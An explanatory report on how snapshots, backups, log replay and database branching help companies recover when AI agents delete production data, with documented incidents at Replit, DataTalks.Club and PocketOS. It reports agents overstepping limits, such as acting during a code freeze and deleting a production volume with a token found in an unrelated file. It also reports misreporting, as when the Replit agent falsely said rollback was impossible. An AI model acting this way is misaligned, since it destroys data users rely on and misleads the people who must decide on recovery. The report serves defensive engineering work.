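# Immutable snapshots and instant rollback as defences against destructive AI actions in production systems

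## What are snapshots, backups and rollback, and what do they protect?

Snapshots and backups are copies of a system's data from an earlier moment. Rollback means returning the system to its state at such a moment after something has gone wrong. Companies have long relied on these defences against failed disks, faulty software and mistakes by staff. AI agents are a newer source of damage. They are AI models that act on a system through tools such as a shell (a program for typed commands), a database connection or a cloud provider's programming interface. Companies now let agents work on production systems, the live systems that serve real users and hold real data, and some agents have deleted such data within seconds. The defences that help afterwards are mostly the same ones, but they work only if a usable copy survives the mistake, and not all copies do.

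### A day at a small online shop

An imaginary shop sells bicycle parts through a website that reads from and writes to one live database of customers, stock and orders. The shop also keeps this data in three other forms. A second server runs a replica, which receives every change to the live database as it happens. The storage system under the live database takes a snapshot every hour, on the hour, and keeps the latest 48. At 02:00 each night, a program makes a backup by copying the whole database to another company's storage in another city, using a password that nobody uses for daily work. An AI agent with its own database login does routine jobs such as correcting stock counts and clearing out old records.

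One Tuesday, a staff member asks the agent to drop (delete outright) the orders table in the shop's test database. But the agent is connected to the live database, and at 14:40 it drops the live table. Checkout needs that table, so the shop can no longer take orders.

The replica does not protect the shop from the deletion. A replica stands ready to take over if the main server fails, as explained in PostgreSQL's *Log-Shipping Standby Servers*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source database. It therefore has to match the live database as closely as possible, and in the usual streaming setup it trails by less than a second. By the time anyone at the shop has read the agent's reply, the table is missing from both servers. PostgreSQL's synchronous mode would not help, because the live server still copies the deletion to the replica and only confirms it once the replica has written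 it to disk. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in the company's book on running large services, concludes that replication is not the same as recoverability, because automatic syncing pushes a mistaken delete to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

The one exception is a delayed replica. AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* describes one that customers can set to lag the original database by up to 24 hours. GitLab (2019), which hosts software projects, described using a delayed replica after a mistaken delete. Engineers paused it, then let it catch up to just before the deletion. The protection comes entirely from the delay, so it is lost if nobody notices the deletion before the replica copies it.

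The shop's 14:00 snapshot still contains the orders. A snapshot records stored data as it was at one moment, so dropping a table in the live database 40 minutes later does not change it. Snapshots are usually compact. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a snapshot as holding only the data that differs from a base, which is often the production data itself. If the base is lost, the snapshots often become unusable too. The 14:00 snapshot therefore protects the shop against a dropped table but may not protect it against the loss of the underlying storage.

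A backup is a copy that an organization keeps in case the original is lost. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe backup as periodic copying to another set of storage devices, some of which may be offline. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability* says backups are valuable because this separation is both logical and physical, so an operator's error will "probably" not affect them. That protection depends on whether the operator's login can access the backup. The organization must also be able to load a backup back into the running application. Google calls copies that don't meet this requirement archives, which may be adequate for an audit but useless in an outage.

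The industry does not use these words consistently. The dictionary of SNIA, the storage industry's trade association, defines a replica in one entry as a copy that applications can use without a restore step, but another entry gives "replica" as a synonym for a backup. The difference determines whether the shop has anything left to restore, so it helps to know when any copy was last updated, and by what.

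Rollback is the act of returning data, code or configuration to an earlier state recorded in one of these copies. When staff at the shop roll the database back to 14:00, they recover the orders table but lose the record of everything customers did between 14:00 and 14:40. A payment made at 14:20 still stands, but the shop no longer has the matching order.

Which copies survive depends on the failure domain, which Google Cloud defines as a resource or group of resources that can fail independently of others, such as a single virtual machine or a whole region of data centres. Those boundaries suit fires and power cuts, but a command can do damage wherever its login has authority. For agents, it is more useful to widen the failure domain to everything that one fault, credential or command can destroy together. If the disks under the live database burn out, the shop loses the live data and the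 snapshots but still has the replica. If the agent drops the table, it disappears from both the live server and the replica, and the shop can recover it from the snapshots. An agent that held the administrator's key to the shop's cloud account could delete both servers and all the snapshots, leaving only the backup in the other city, which has a separate password. A 2018 article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, recommends placing copies in different failure domains so that some will survive any foreseeable disaster. For agents, that means listing what each login can reach as well as where each machine is.

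### Measuring the loss and the outage

How well the shop recovered depends on how much data it lost and how long it was out of service. Planners set a limit for each in advance.

The recovery point objective (RPO) sets a limit on acceptable data loss. NIST's 2010 contingency planning guide for US federal systems defines it as "the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage". Chandramouli and Hibbard express it as a duration, the longest period before a failure for which losing changes is acceptable. A duration is more convenient because nobody knows in advance when a failure will happen.

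The main text of NIST's guide defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the longest a system resource can be unavailable before the effect on other resources and the business becomes unacceptable. The guide's glossary counts only the time spent in the recovery phase, which leaves out the time it takes somebody to notice the outage. Customers wait through that time too, so it is better to plan with the stricter definition, which runs from the start of the interruption until service is restored.

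Suppose the shop has set both objectives at one hour. Its Tuesday then looks like this:

| Time | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The nightly backup runs | |
| 14:00 | The storage system records the last good snapshot | Data loss counts from here |
| 14:40 | The agent drops the orders table and checkout stops | Data loss: 40 minutes (RPO: 60). The outage begins |
| 14:48 | Staff notice that no orders are arriving | |
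| 15:00 | The storage system records a snapshot of the damaged database | |
| 15:25 | Staff finish restoring the 14:00 snapshot and checkout works | Outage: 45 minutes (RTO: 60) |

The shop met both objectives, partly by luck, because a deletion at 14:59 would have lost 59 minutes of orders. The interval between snapshots determines the most data a business can lose, which is why Chandramouli and Hibbard advise that a business able to lose no more than five minutes of data should take snapshots at least every five minutes. If the agent had also destroyed the snapshots, the shop would have had to restore the 02:00 backup and would have lost 12 hours and 40 minutes of orders. The shop could also restore the 15:00 snapshot by mistake, since it is the newest copy and is intact, but it was taken after the deletion and has no orders table.

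The business has still not fully recovered at 15:25, because staff have to reconstruct the missing 40 minutes of orders, perhaps from the payment company's records. NIST uses a separate term, maximum tolerable downtime, for the total disruption a business process can withstand. It notes that the RTO must normally be shorter than this because re-entering lost work also takes time.

Tight objectives cost money, and no single copy meets all of them. Google gives rough figures for a hypothetical system in which a transaction reaches a replica in seconds, exporting a snapshot of the database to files takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of the underlying file system takes hours. Restoring probably takes about as long as copying did. Several copies are needed because the newest is the most exposed to a mistake, while the best separated tends to be the oldest and the slowest to restore.

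### Deletion, silent corruption and bad configuration

A dropped table is the simplest kind of damage. It is easy to notice because pages fail and orders stop, and operators can restore the latest copy from before the deletion, using a snapshot if one survives and a backup otherwise. Many systems also use soft deletion, which hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Google makes soft deletion its first layer of protection, ahead of backups, and reports that it works well against accidental deletions.

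Silent corruption is harder to handle because, as Chandramouli and Hibbard point out, data can be wrong without causing any error. Suppose the shop asks its agent to tidy customers' postcodes, and the agent strips the leading zeros. Every page still loads, but parcels begin to go astray, and it takes nine days for somebody to connect the complaints. By then all 48 hourly snapshots contain the bad postcodes, because the oldest is only two days old. The shop needs a backup from before the change, which it has only if it keeps backups for longer than nine days.

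Even with that backup, staff cannot roll the whole database back without losing nine days of genuine orders. They have to restore the old copy alongside the live database and copy over only the postcodes, leaving out customers who have since moved. Google warns that this kind of merging greatly complicates a restore. Its study of 19 data recovery efforts found that the most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The most difficult cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the bug was released. Defending against silent corruption therefore requires keeping old copies and checking the data regularly, so that somebody finds the damage while a clean copy still exists.

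A bad configuration change doesn't damage data, at least at first. Suppose the agent edits the setting that tells the website where to find the payment service, and checkout fails. The database is still correct, so restoring the 14:00 snapshot would leave the fault in place and lose any orders placed since then. The shop needs its last known good configuration, the most recent one that passed defined health checks in production. NIST's guide recommends the broader ability to return a system to a "known state" after a failure. Its description of a known secure state includes configuration settings, reinstalled software and data from backups, followed by a full test, so backing up only the database covers just part of what is needed.

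The categories overlap. If the agent had changed the shop's tax rate instead, checkout would have kept working but written a wrong total into every order. Restoring the old rate stops new errors but doesn't correct the totals already stored, so unless someone catches a configuration mistake quickly, it turns into silent corruption.

### When the operator is an agent

A person could cause any of the damage described so far. A tired administrator can drop the wrong table, and the command runs just as quickly. People and agents differ mainly in how they respond when something goes wrong. A person who sees an unexpected error is likely to stop and perhaps call a colleague. An agent with a task to finish can run another command a few seconds later. For instance, it could create an empty orders table so that the website stops failing, which would hide the loss. A human may have no time to step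 in, so any copy the shop will need has to exist before the agent starts work.

Agents also perform many actions, so even a low error rate can lead to serious incidents. In a hypothetical case where an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and one in 100,000 does serious harm, a serious incident occurs every 100 days on average. The volume also complicates recovery, because the harmful change is among thousands of good ones, and staff must work out which moment to return to and how much good work they are willing to lose.

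The agent at the shop logged in with its own valid account and used a permission that the account had. The database accepted the request as authorised, and the replica applied the change as usual. Defences that look for intruders would not detect this. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that organisations protect the copies they keep for recovery from cyberattacks with separate credentials from those used for day-to-day duties, so that a stolen administrator's login cannot reach them. An agent that has been given an administrator's login can do the same harm as a thief, and the same separation limits it.

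NIST prefers prevention to recovery wherever prevention is feasible and affordable, but calls it "virtually impossible" to eliminate every risk. At the shop, a stricter permission would have stopped the agent from dropping the table at 14:40, since an agent that corrects stock counts has no need to drop tables. But no permission would have saved the postcodes, because the agent needed the right to change customer records in order to correct them, and a database cannot distinguish a good correction from a bad one.

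## What happened when AI agents deleted production data?

AI agents have deleted production databases. Three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to show what the agent was doing, what it destroyed, which copy survived and who could reach that copy. The data was recovered in all three, but in two of them the customer could not restore it alone because their control panel no longer showed the copy they needed.

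### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds and runs applications from written requests. The project was under a code freeze, so nobody, including the agent, was supposed to change the live system. Fortune, which does not give the exact command, reported that the agent ran commands on it anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent's next statement turned out to be false.

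The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the company's checkpoints (saved states a user can return to) had reversed the deletion, and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said the data could not be restored. Neither report says how long recovery took or mentions any records still missing.

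A customer who believed the agent could have lost the data. Replit responded by having the agent search the company's documentation before it answers questions about recovery. That should help, but it is safer for the owner to know the recovery options beforehand than to ask the agent that caused the damage. Replit's chief executive also announced that development and production databases would be separated automatically, which would have kept an agent working on the development database away from the production one.

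### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs online courses on a platform that held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published an hour-by-hour account of the database's deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

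They used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without the file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, explaining that it would be cleaner to use Terraform to remove resources it had created. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.

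At about 11 p.m. the command removed the database, the private network around it, the servers and the load balancers that split traffic among them. It also deleted the automated snapshots. Grigorev could see in the event log that AWS had made one at 2 a.m. that day, but he could not open it, and AWS support later confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database. A single failure could take down both websites because he had put them in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them apart.

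AWS support staff then found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console or access himself. He had bought a higher level of support to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his bill, and by about 12:30 a.m. he knew that a copy existed. The support engineer passed the case to an internal team, and the platform came back at about 10 p.m. on Friday, roughly a day after the deletion.

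One table in the restored database held 1,943,200 rows, and Grigorev reports no missing work. But he does not say when AWS made the hidden snapshot. If it was the 2 a.m. snapshot, the restored database would lack anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. His account also does not suggest that AWS had promised to keep such a copy, so relying on one for recovery would be unwise. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

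### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When it ran into a login problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS.

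The agent deleted the volume using a token, a digital key, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the company instructions. Crane said this took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database.

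The backups also disappeared from view. According to Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so Crane concluded that his were gone. PocketOS restored the newest copy he could use, which was three months old, but on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars that the software had no reservations for. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

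Reports of what happened next conflict, mainly because many rely on Crane's first post. He published it on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, which matches the 24 April date in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces that post dated Monday 27 April, probably because of a time-zone difference.

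Both sides confirmed the outcome to ABC News or in public posts. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out, and Cooper gave the same figure. PocketOS was therefore without its current data for about two days. Much of the delay before the restore was caused by a misunderstanding. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) quotes a Railway employee's account that a support engineer had thought somebody was already working on the request. Chandler's article, dated 4 May, still says PocketOS recovered using the three-month-old backup, which was accurate on Saturday but out of date by Sunday night.

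In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". He explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every customer's data, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The agent's request had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, so Crane reasonably but wrongly concluded that they were gone.

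Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery. Crane's confirmation counts for more, because he had publicly attacked the company and contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab does not say how old the restored copy was or how PocketOS combined it with whatever the rental firms had entered since Friday, and "all their data" may not include that weekend's work.

### Which deletions could Railway undo?

Railway already had a defence against this kind of mistake, called soft deletion. If a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it and emailed the customer a link to restore it. That delay would have given Crane until Sunday afternoon to undo the damage himself, but it did not apply to deletions through the API, which took effect at once.

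Railway's staff knew about the difference before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer wrote on the company's support forum that they had used the same API request to delete one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). In the thread's only reply, a Railway employee said that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups, but if Railway kept them for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, a copy of that volume may have existed too. Crane, by contrast, reached the chief executive after a post that gathered more than 6.8 million views.

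After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and began to delay the deletion of backups. The delay had previously covered only the route that people use. Covering the API matters for agents in particular because, as Abdelwahab notes, they tend to work through it.

The new delay still has a limit, which another customer, docrocket-mad, discovered around the start of May. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, they asked for help about 20 minutes after losing the bookings, customer list and financial records of a children's science education business. The database command in the title deletes a schema, which is a named group of tables, and everything in it. It is unclear from the thread whether a person or an agent ran the command, so this doesn't count as an agent incident, but an agent with a database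 login could run the same command.

The customer had read Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. The reply marked as the solution on the forum was a refusal. According to the reply, PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume through Railway's API, whereas this customer's volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway could not reverse individual commands inside a customer's database unless the customer had made backups, and this customer had none in the dashboard. This does not fully explain the refusal, because a disaster backup from the previous day, if Railway had one, ought to have contained the missing tables.

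When the thread closed, docrocket-mad had a copy of the damaged database's files and was trying to rebuild the data from PostgreSQL's log of changes. The outcome is unknown.

For recovery, the level at which an agent acts can matter as much as what it destroys. Railway's delay applies to deleting volumes because those are what Railway manages. Dropping every table in a database leaves the volume intact, so it doesn't trigger the delay. If PocketOS's agent had logged in to the database and dropped the tables, PocketOS would have had no 48-hour window, even under the new rules.

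### Two disputed cases

An AWS interruption in December 2025 may have begun when an AI agent deleted part of a production system. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

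Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It also denied that a second event reported by the newspaper had affected AWS.

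Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because an agent using an engineer's overly broad permissions can delete something. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted the environment. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length.

Nobody has reported lost data. If the newspaper is right, recreating an environment can take most of a day even at a company with Amazon's resources. The public accounts don't include how the engineers recovered or whether they had an earlier state to return to.

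The evidence is weaker that an agent erased a Swedish television series. On the morning of 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet quoted anonymous sources as saying that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, with no way to restore it. Örn (2026) repeated the claim for a Swedish news service in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, under a headline that presented the agent's role as fact. The claim spread quickly, perhaps because it resembled earlier incidents. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentioned that Claude Code had deleted nearly 50,000 files from a developer's personal project in 103 seconds a few weeks earlier.

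According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster TV4 first reported a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted on its own and the main problem was a failed backup. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff and no involvement of AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

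This case should not count as a deletion by an agent, because TV4 is the only named source on the cause and nobody has publicly produced evidence against its account. That account still calls for some caution, since the investigation ended within a day and TV4 was not a neutral party.

The case is still informative about recovery. The edit had no working backup, but Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the raw footage survived. The producers could therefore make the series again, although this meant moving the premiere from 22 November into 2027. Many businesses have similar source material from which they could rebuild a lost product given enough time. This material protects against permanent loss but does very little to shorten recovery.

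### What the incident records count

*The Agent Incident Registry* is the fullest public list of such events. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate reports from sources such as incident databases, security advisories and the press, then merged duplicates to produce 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, which show that somebody made the claim but don't verify every detail.

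In 285 of the 487 records, researchers reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack rather than describing an accident, and only five of those cases harmed anybody. A generative AI system itself acted in 336 of the registry's records, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. The cases closest to Replit and PocketOS are the 38 in which such a system acted and no attacker was involved, and 34 of them caused real harm. However, 38 is not a count of deletions, because these cases include other mishaps, such as an agent publishing something nobody asked it to publish.

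The paper warns against reading the 24% as the chance that an agent's mistake does harm. The share depends on who publishes, and it rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out. It is also much higher for fully autonomous systems (54%) than for assistants (8%). Autonomy may be dangerous, but the registry can't establish that, because its records on assistants are mostly researchers' demonstrations, while a far larger proportion of its records on autonomous systems describe real events.

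The registry can't be used to calculate an incident rate because it has no figure for how many tasks agents carried out on production systems, including the uneventful ones. Its authors disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how large the problem appears.

These records contain the least information about recovery. Kumar and colleagues say that their sources rarely establish whether harm was reversible, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources contain nothing about how any safeguards performed. Their paper opens with the Replit deletion as an example of an event that caused "real data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, likewise records Grigorev's loss but leaves out the restore a day later. A count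 of permanent losses based on such entries would be too high.

Other errors are harder to correct because the cases never become public. A company that restores a dropped table from a snapshot within ten minutes has little reason to announce it, and Kumar and colleagues observe that people seldom report controls that worked. Public cases therefore make recovery look slower and more dramatic than it probably is. But a company that has permanently lost customers' data may also keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, which would make full recovery look more likely than it is. The Kiro case came out only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Nobody knows which kind of unreported case is more common, so three full recoveries out of three are weak evidence of the next company's odds.

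## How do snapshots and fast restores work?

The bicycle shop can take a snapshot every hour because each one copies almost no data. Storage systems, databases and agent sandboxes all make snapshots fast by using copy-on-write. Two versions of the data share whatever is unchanged, and the system stores separate copies only of what changes.

### A disk with three blocks

A disk holds data in numbered blocks of a fixed size, often 4 kilobytes. Suppose the shop's disk had only three blocks, containing customers (A), stock (B) and orders (C). The storage system keeps a map showing where each block's contents are stored.

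| Step | Live disk's map | Snapshot's map | Contents in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the snapshot | A, B, C | none | A, B, C |
| The system takes a snapshot | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| The agent overwrites the orders block | A, B, D | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Staff restore the snapshot | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C, plus D until the system clears it away |

The snapshot copies only the map. When the agent overwrites the orders, the system writes the new contents (D) to a free place and points the live map there. The old orders stay where they were because the snapshot's map still points to them. To restore, the system replaces the live map with the snapshot's map, without moving any blocks.

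A bigger disk needs a bigger map, but the map is so much smaller than the data that the extra size hardly matters. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared cloning with full copying in a database designed to give agents their own versions of tables. Cloning a 100 GB table took 0.20 seconds and 314 KB of storage, while a full copy took 114.6 seconds and 34 GB, about a hundred thousand times as much space.

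A new snapshot takes up almost no space, but the system has to keep the old version of every block that changes afterwards. If the agent rewrites all three blocks, the snapshot takes up as much space as a full copy. Deleting old data doesn't free space while a snapshot still refers to it. Gou and colleagues list this build-up as an open problem for agents that create versions constantly.

Snapshots also slow down writes in some systems. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device-mapper snapshot support* describes a design that keeps live data in place and copies the old contents to a separate area before overwriting them. Each snapshot has its own area, so one write can require several copies. With the shop's 48 hourly snapshots, changing a block that had stayed the same for two days could require 48 copies. A restore has to copy the saved blocks back, but it does so in the background while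 people use the disk.

The separate area can also fill up, and Linux then disables the snapshot. In the documentation's example, a 1 GB disk has a 100 MB area for its snapshot. An agent that rewrote just over a tenth of that disk could destroy the snapshot without permission to delete it. Staff therefore need to monitor the free space as well as protect snapshots from deletion.

### What was still in memory?

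Applications keep recent changes in memory before writing them to disk. A crash-consistent snapshot misses those changes because it captures only what is on the disk at that moment, as if the machine had lost power. For an application-consistent snapshot, the application first writes its pending changes to disk. Google Cloud's *Create application-consistent snapshots* recommends either using the application's own command for this or stopping the application before taking the snapshot.

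Advice differs on whether crash-consistent snapshots are enough. *The Tale of App Consistent Snapshots* (Berk, 2025) explains that snapshots of Amazon's EBS disks are crash-consistent by default and recommends application-consistent ones for databases. Google Cloud says crash-consistent snapshots work well for most applications. The risk of using them for databases is usually modest because database designers expect power cuts. Microsoft's Azure Backup guidance notes that a database can check restored data against its own transaction log. An application that writes to several files without such a log may have no way to repair a half-finished change.

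Databases that spread their files over several disks need more care. If the storage system takes a snapshot of the data disk three seconds before it takes one of the log disk, the two may be inconsistent. According to AWS's *Improving Oracle backup and recovery performance with Amazon EBS multi-volume crash-consistent snapshots*, customers before May 2019 had to put an Oracle database into backup mode and take a snapshot of each disk separately. AWS now offers crash-consistent snapshots that cover several disks at once.

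### Replaying the log to just before a mistake

Restoring from an hourly snapshot can lose almost an hour of orders. Point-in-time recovery can reduce that loss to seconds by using the record of changes that many databases already keep.

PostgreSQL writes each change to a write-ahead log before it changes its data files. The log is mainly there for crashes, because after a power cut the database can replay recent entries to return to a consistent state. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to combine the log with an older copy of the database and return to a chosen moment. At the shop, it would work like this:

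1. Staff turn on archiving in advance. PostgreSQL normally divides the log into 16 MB files and copies each one to separate storage once it is full.
2. At 02:00 a program makes a base backup, which is a copy of the database's files. The database keeps running, so the copy may mix older and newer data, but replaying the log corrects this.
3. At 14:40 the agent drops the orders table, and PostgreSQL records that command in the log like any other change.
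4. Staff stop the server and set aside its damaged files, including any log entries that it has not archived yet.
5. They load the 02:00 copy and set a stopping point of 14:39:59.
6. PostgreSQL replays more than 12 hours of changes in order and stops just before the deletion.
7. Staff check the result before letting customers back in. If they chose the wrong moment, they start again with a different one.

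The shop loses about a second of orders instead of the 40 minutes it lost with the 14:00 snapshot. Staff can safely try several stopping points because PostgreSQL starts a new timeline after each recovery. Each new log file has the timeline's number in its name, so it does not overwrite the earlier history.

Finding the right moment to restore to can be the hard part when an agent has made thousands of changes. PostgreSQL lets staff choose a time, a transaction number or a named restore point, but according to its documentation, no tools can reliably identify the right transaction number. Staff could create a named restore point before each agent task so that they don't have to work out afterwards when the damage began.

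Restoring from the log also requires the older copy. PostgreSQL needs an unbroken series of log files going back to the start of the base backup, but a server without archiving normally keeps only a few files and reuses them. This may be why docrocket-mad, the Railway customer with the damaged database, had such a difficult recovery. An export made with `pg_dump`, a common PostgreSQL backup tool, cannot serve as the starting copy because it lacks information that the replay needs.

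Replay can also be slow, because PostgreSQL has to repeat the changes made since the last base backup. A database that takes moments to snapshot may still take hours to recover this way. More frequent base backups shorten the wait but take up more storage.

The procedure restores every database on the server and cannot restore one table on its own, so a partial repair like the one to the postcodes needs a second server to hold the old version. Staff have to restore PostgreSQL's configuration files separately, because people edit them outside the database and the log does not cover them.

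Archiving can miss the most recent changes, because PostgreSQL copies a log file only when it is full, and a quiet shop's database may take a long time to fill one. This doesn't matter after a dropped table, because the newest entries are still on the server. If an agent deletes the whole disk, as at PocketOS, those entries are lost. PostgreSQL can start a new file at set intervals to limit the loss, and its documentation suggests about a minute.

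### Giving the agent a branch to work on

Copy-on-write also makes it practical to give an agent its own copy of the database before it starts. This copy, called a branch, is writable and shares unchanged data with the original. *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, from the PostgreSQL hosting company Neon, says creating a branch takes seconds regardless of the database's size and needs no extra storage until somebody writes to it. Each branch has its own computing power and connection details.

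If the shop had given its agent only a branch's connection details, the agent could have dropped the orders table without affecting customers. Staff could then have deleted the branch and created another. But a branch protects production only if the agent has no other route to production, and PocketOS's agent found one in an unrelated file. A branch also can't replace a backup, because it usually depends on the same storage as the original.

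*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways that databases create branches. Neon records the point in the write-ahead log where the branch begins and rebuilds data pages from the log when needed. Dolt stores data in a tree, so creating a branch adds a pointer to one version of the root. PostgreSQL 18 can use the file system's copy-on-write, but it has to disconnect everyone from the original database while cloning it, which would interrupt a live shop.

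Moving good work from a branch back to production is harder than creating the branch. If an agent spends an hour correcting stock counts on a branch while customers keep ordering, replacing the live database with the branch would lose those orders. Databricks' Lakebase service can reset a branch to match its parent, but not the parent to match a branch. Users have to apply schema changes to the parent with their usual tools.

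The database built by Gou and colleagues can merge an agent's branch with the live table. It compares both with the version they started from. If only the agent changed a row, the database takes the agent's version, and if only a customer changed it, the database keeps the live version. If both changed the same row in different ways, the user can keep the live version, take the agent's or cancel the merge.

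Staff can also list the differences before merging. With a million changed rows, this took 3.27 seconds in a table with a primary key (a column that identifies each row), compared with 431.50 seconds for an ordinary database query. Anyone checking this list could have seen that the shop's postcodes were losing their leading zeros before any parcel went astray. A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. For example, the agent and a customer could each add an order that fits within a credit limit, but the two orders together might exceed it.

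Branching does not yet work well for agents that explore many possibilities at once. Ang and colleagues tested six systems on five kinds of agent work, and none completed all five within two hours. Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create branches and up to 1,500 times as long to switch between them. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026), an account of the same project by DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind it, describes a 1,000-step search. Neon completed 33 steps before reaching its limit of 20 active branches, and Dolt completed 170 before the two hours ran out.

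Gou and colleagues used a newer design to run 1,000 agents at once, each with its own branch, in 400 seconds, while Dolt failed to finish within two hours. Most of the authors work for the company that makes the newer database, so their choice of tests deserves some caution. An agent correcting stock counts needs only one branch, so these limits matter much more for large searches than for protecting a production database from a mistake.

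### File checkpoints in coding agents

Coding agents work mainly on files, and several products save copies that users can restore. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes how Hermes Agent can save a copy of a project before it edits a file or runs a destructive command such as `rm`, which deletes files. The feature is off by default. It stores the copies in a hidden repository in Git, a version-control tool, and does not change the project's own Git history.

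Hermes limits what a user can recover. It excludes files over 10 MB and skips directories with more than 50,000 files, not counting files in some folders, such as those for installed packages. A small business's entire database can be a single file larger than 10 MB, so the checkpoint may omit the most important file. By default, Hermes keeps up to 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total. It does not take checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container, a common way of isolating an agent from the rest of the computer.

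Hermes makes at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn of the conversation. If the agent makes nine useful edits and then a harmful one in the same turn, there may be no checkpoint between them. If a checkpoint fails, the command still runs, which avoids interrupting the user's work but means the agent can delete a file that Hermes failed to save.

Before restoring files, Hermes saves the current state so that the user can undo the rollback. To protect the user's own edits, it normally restores only files that still match what its editing tools last wrote. Based on the documentation, however, a file that the agent changed with a shell command could look like one the user had edited. Recovering it may require the `--all` option, which also overwrites the user's edits.

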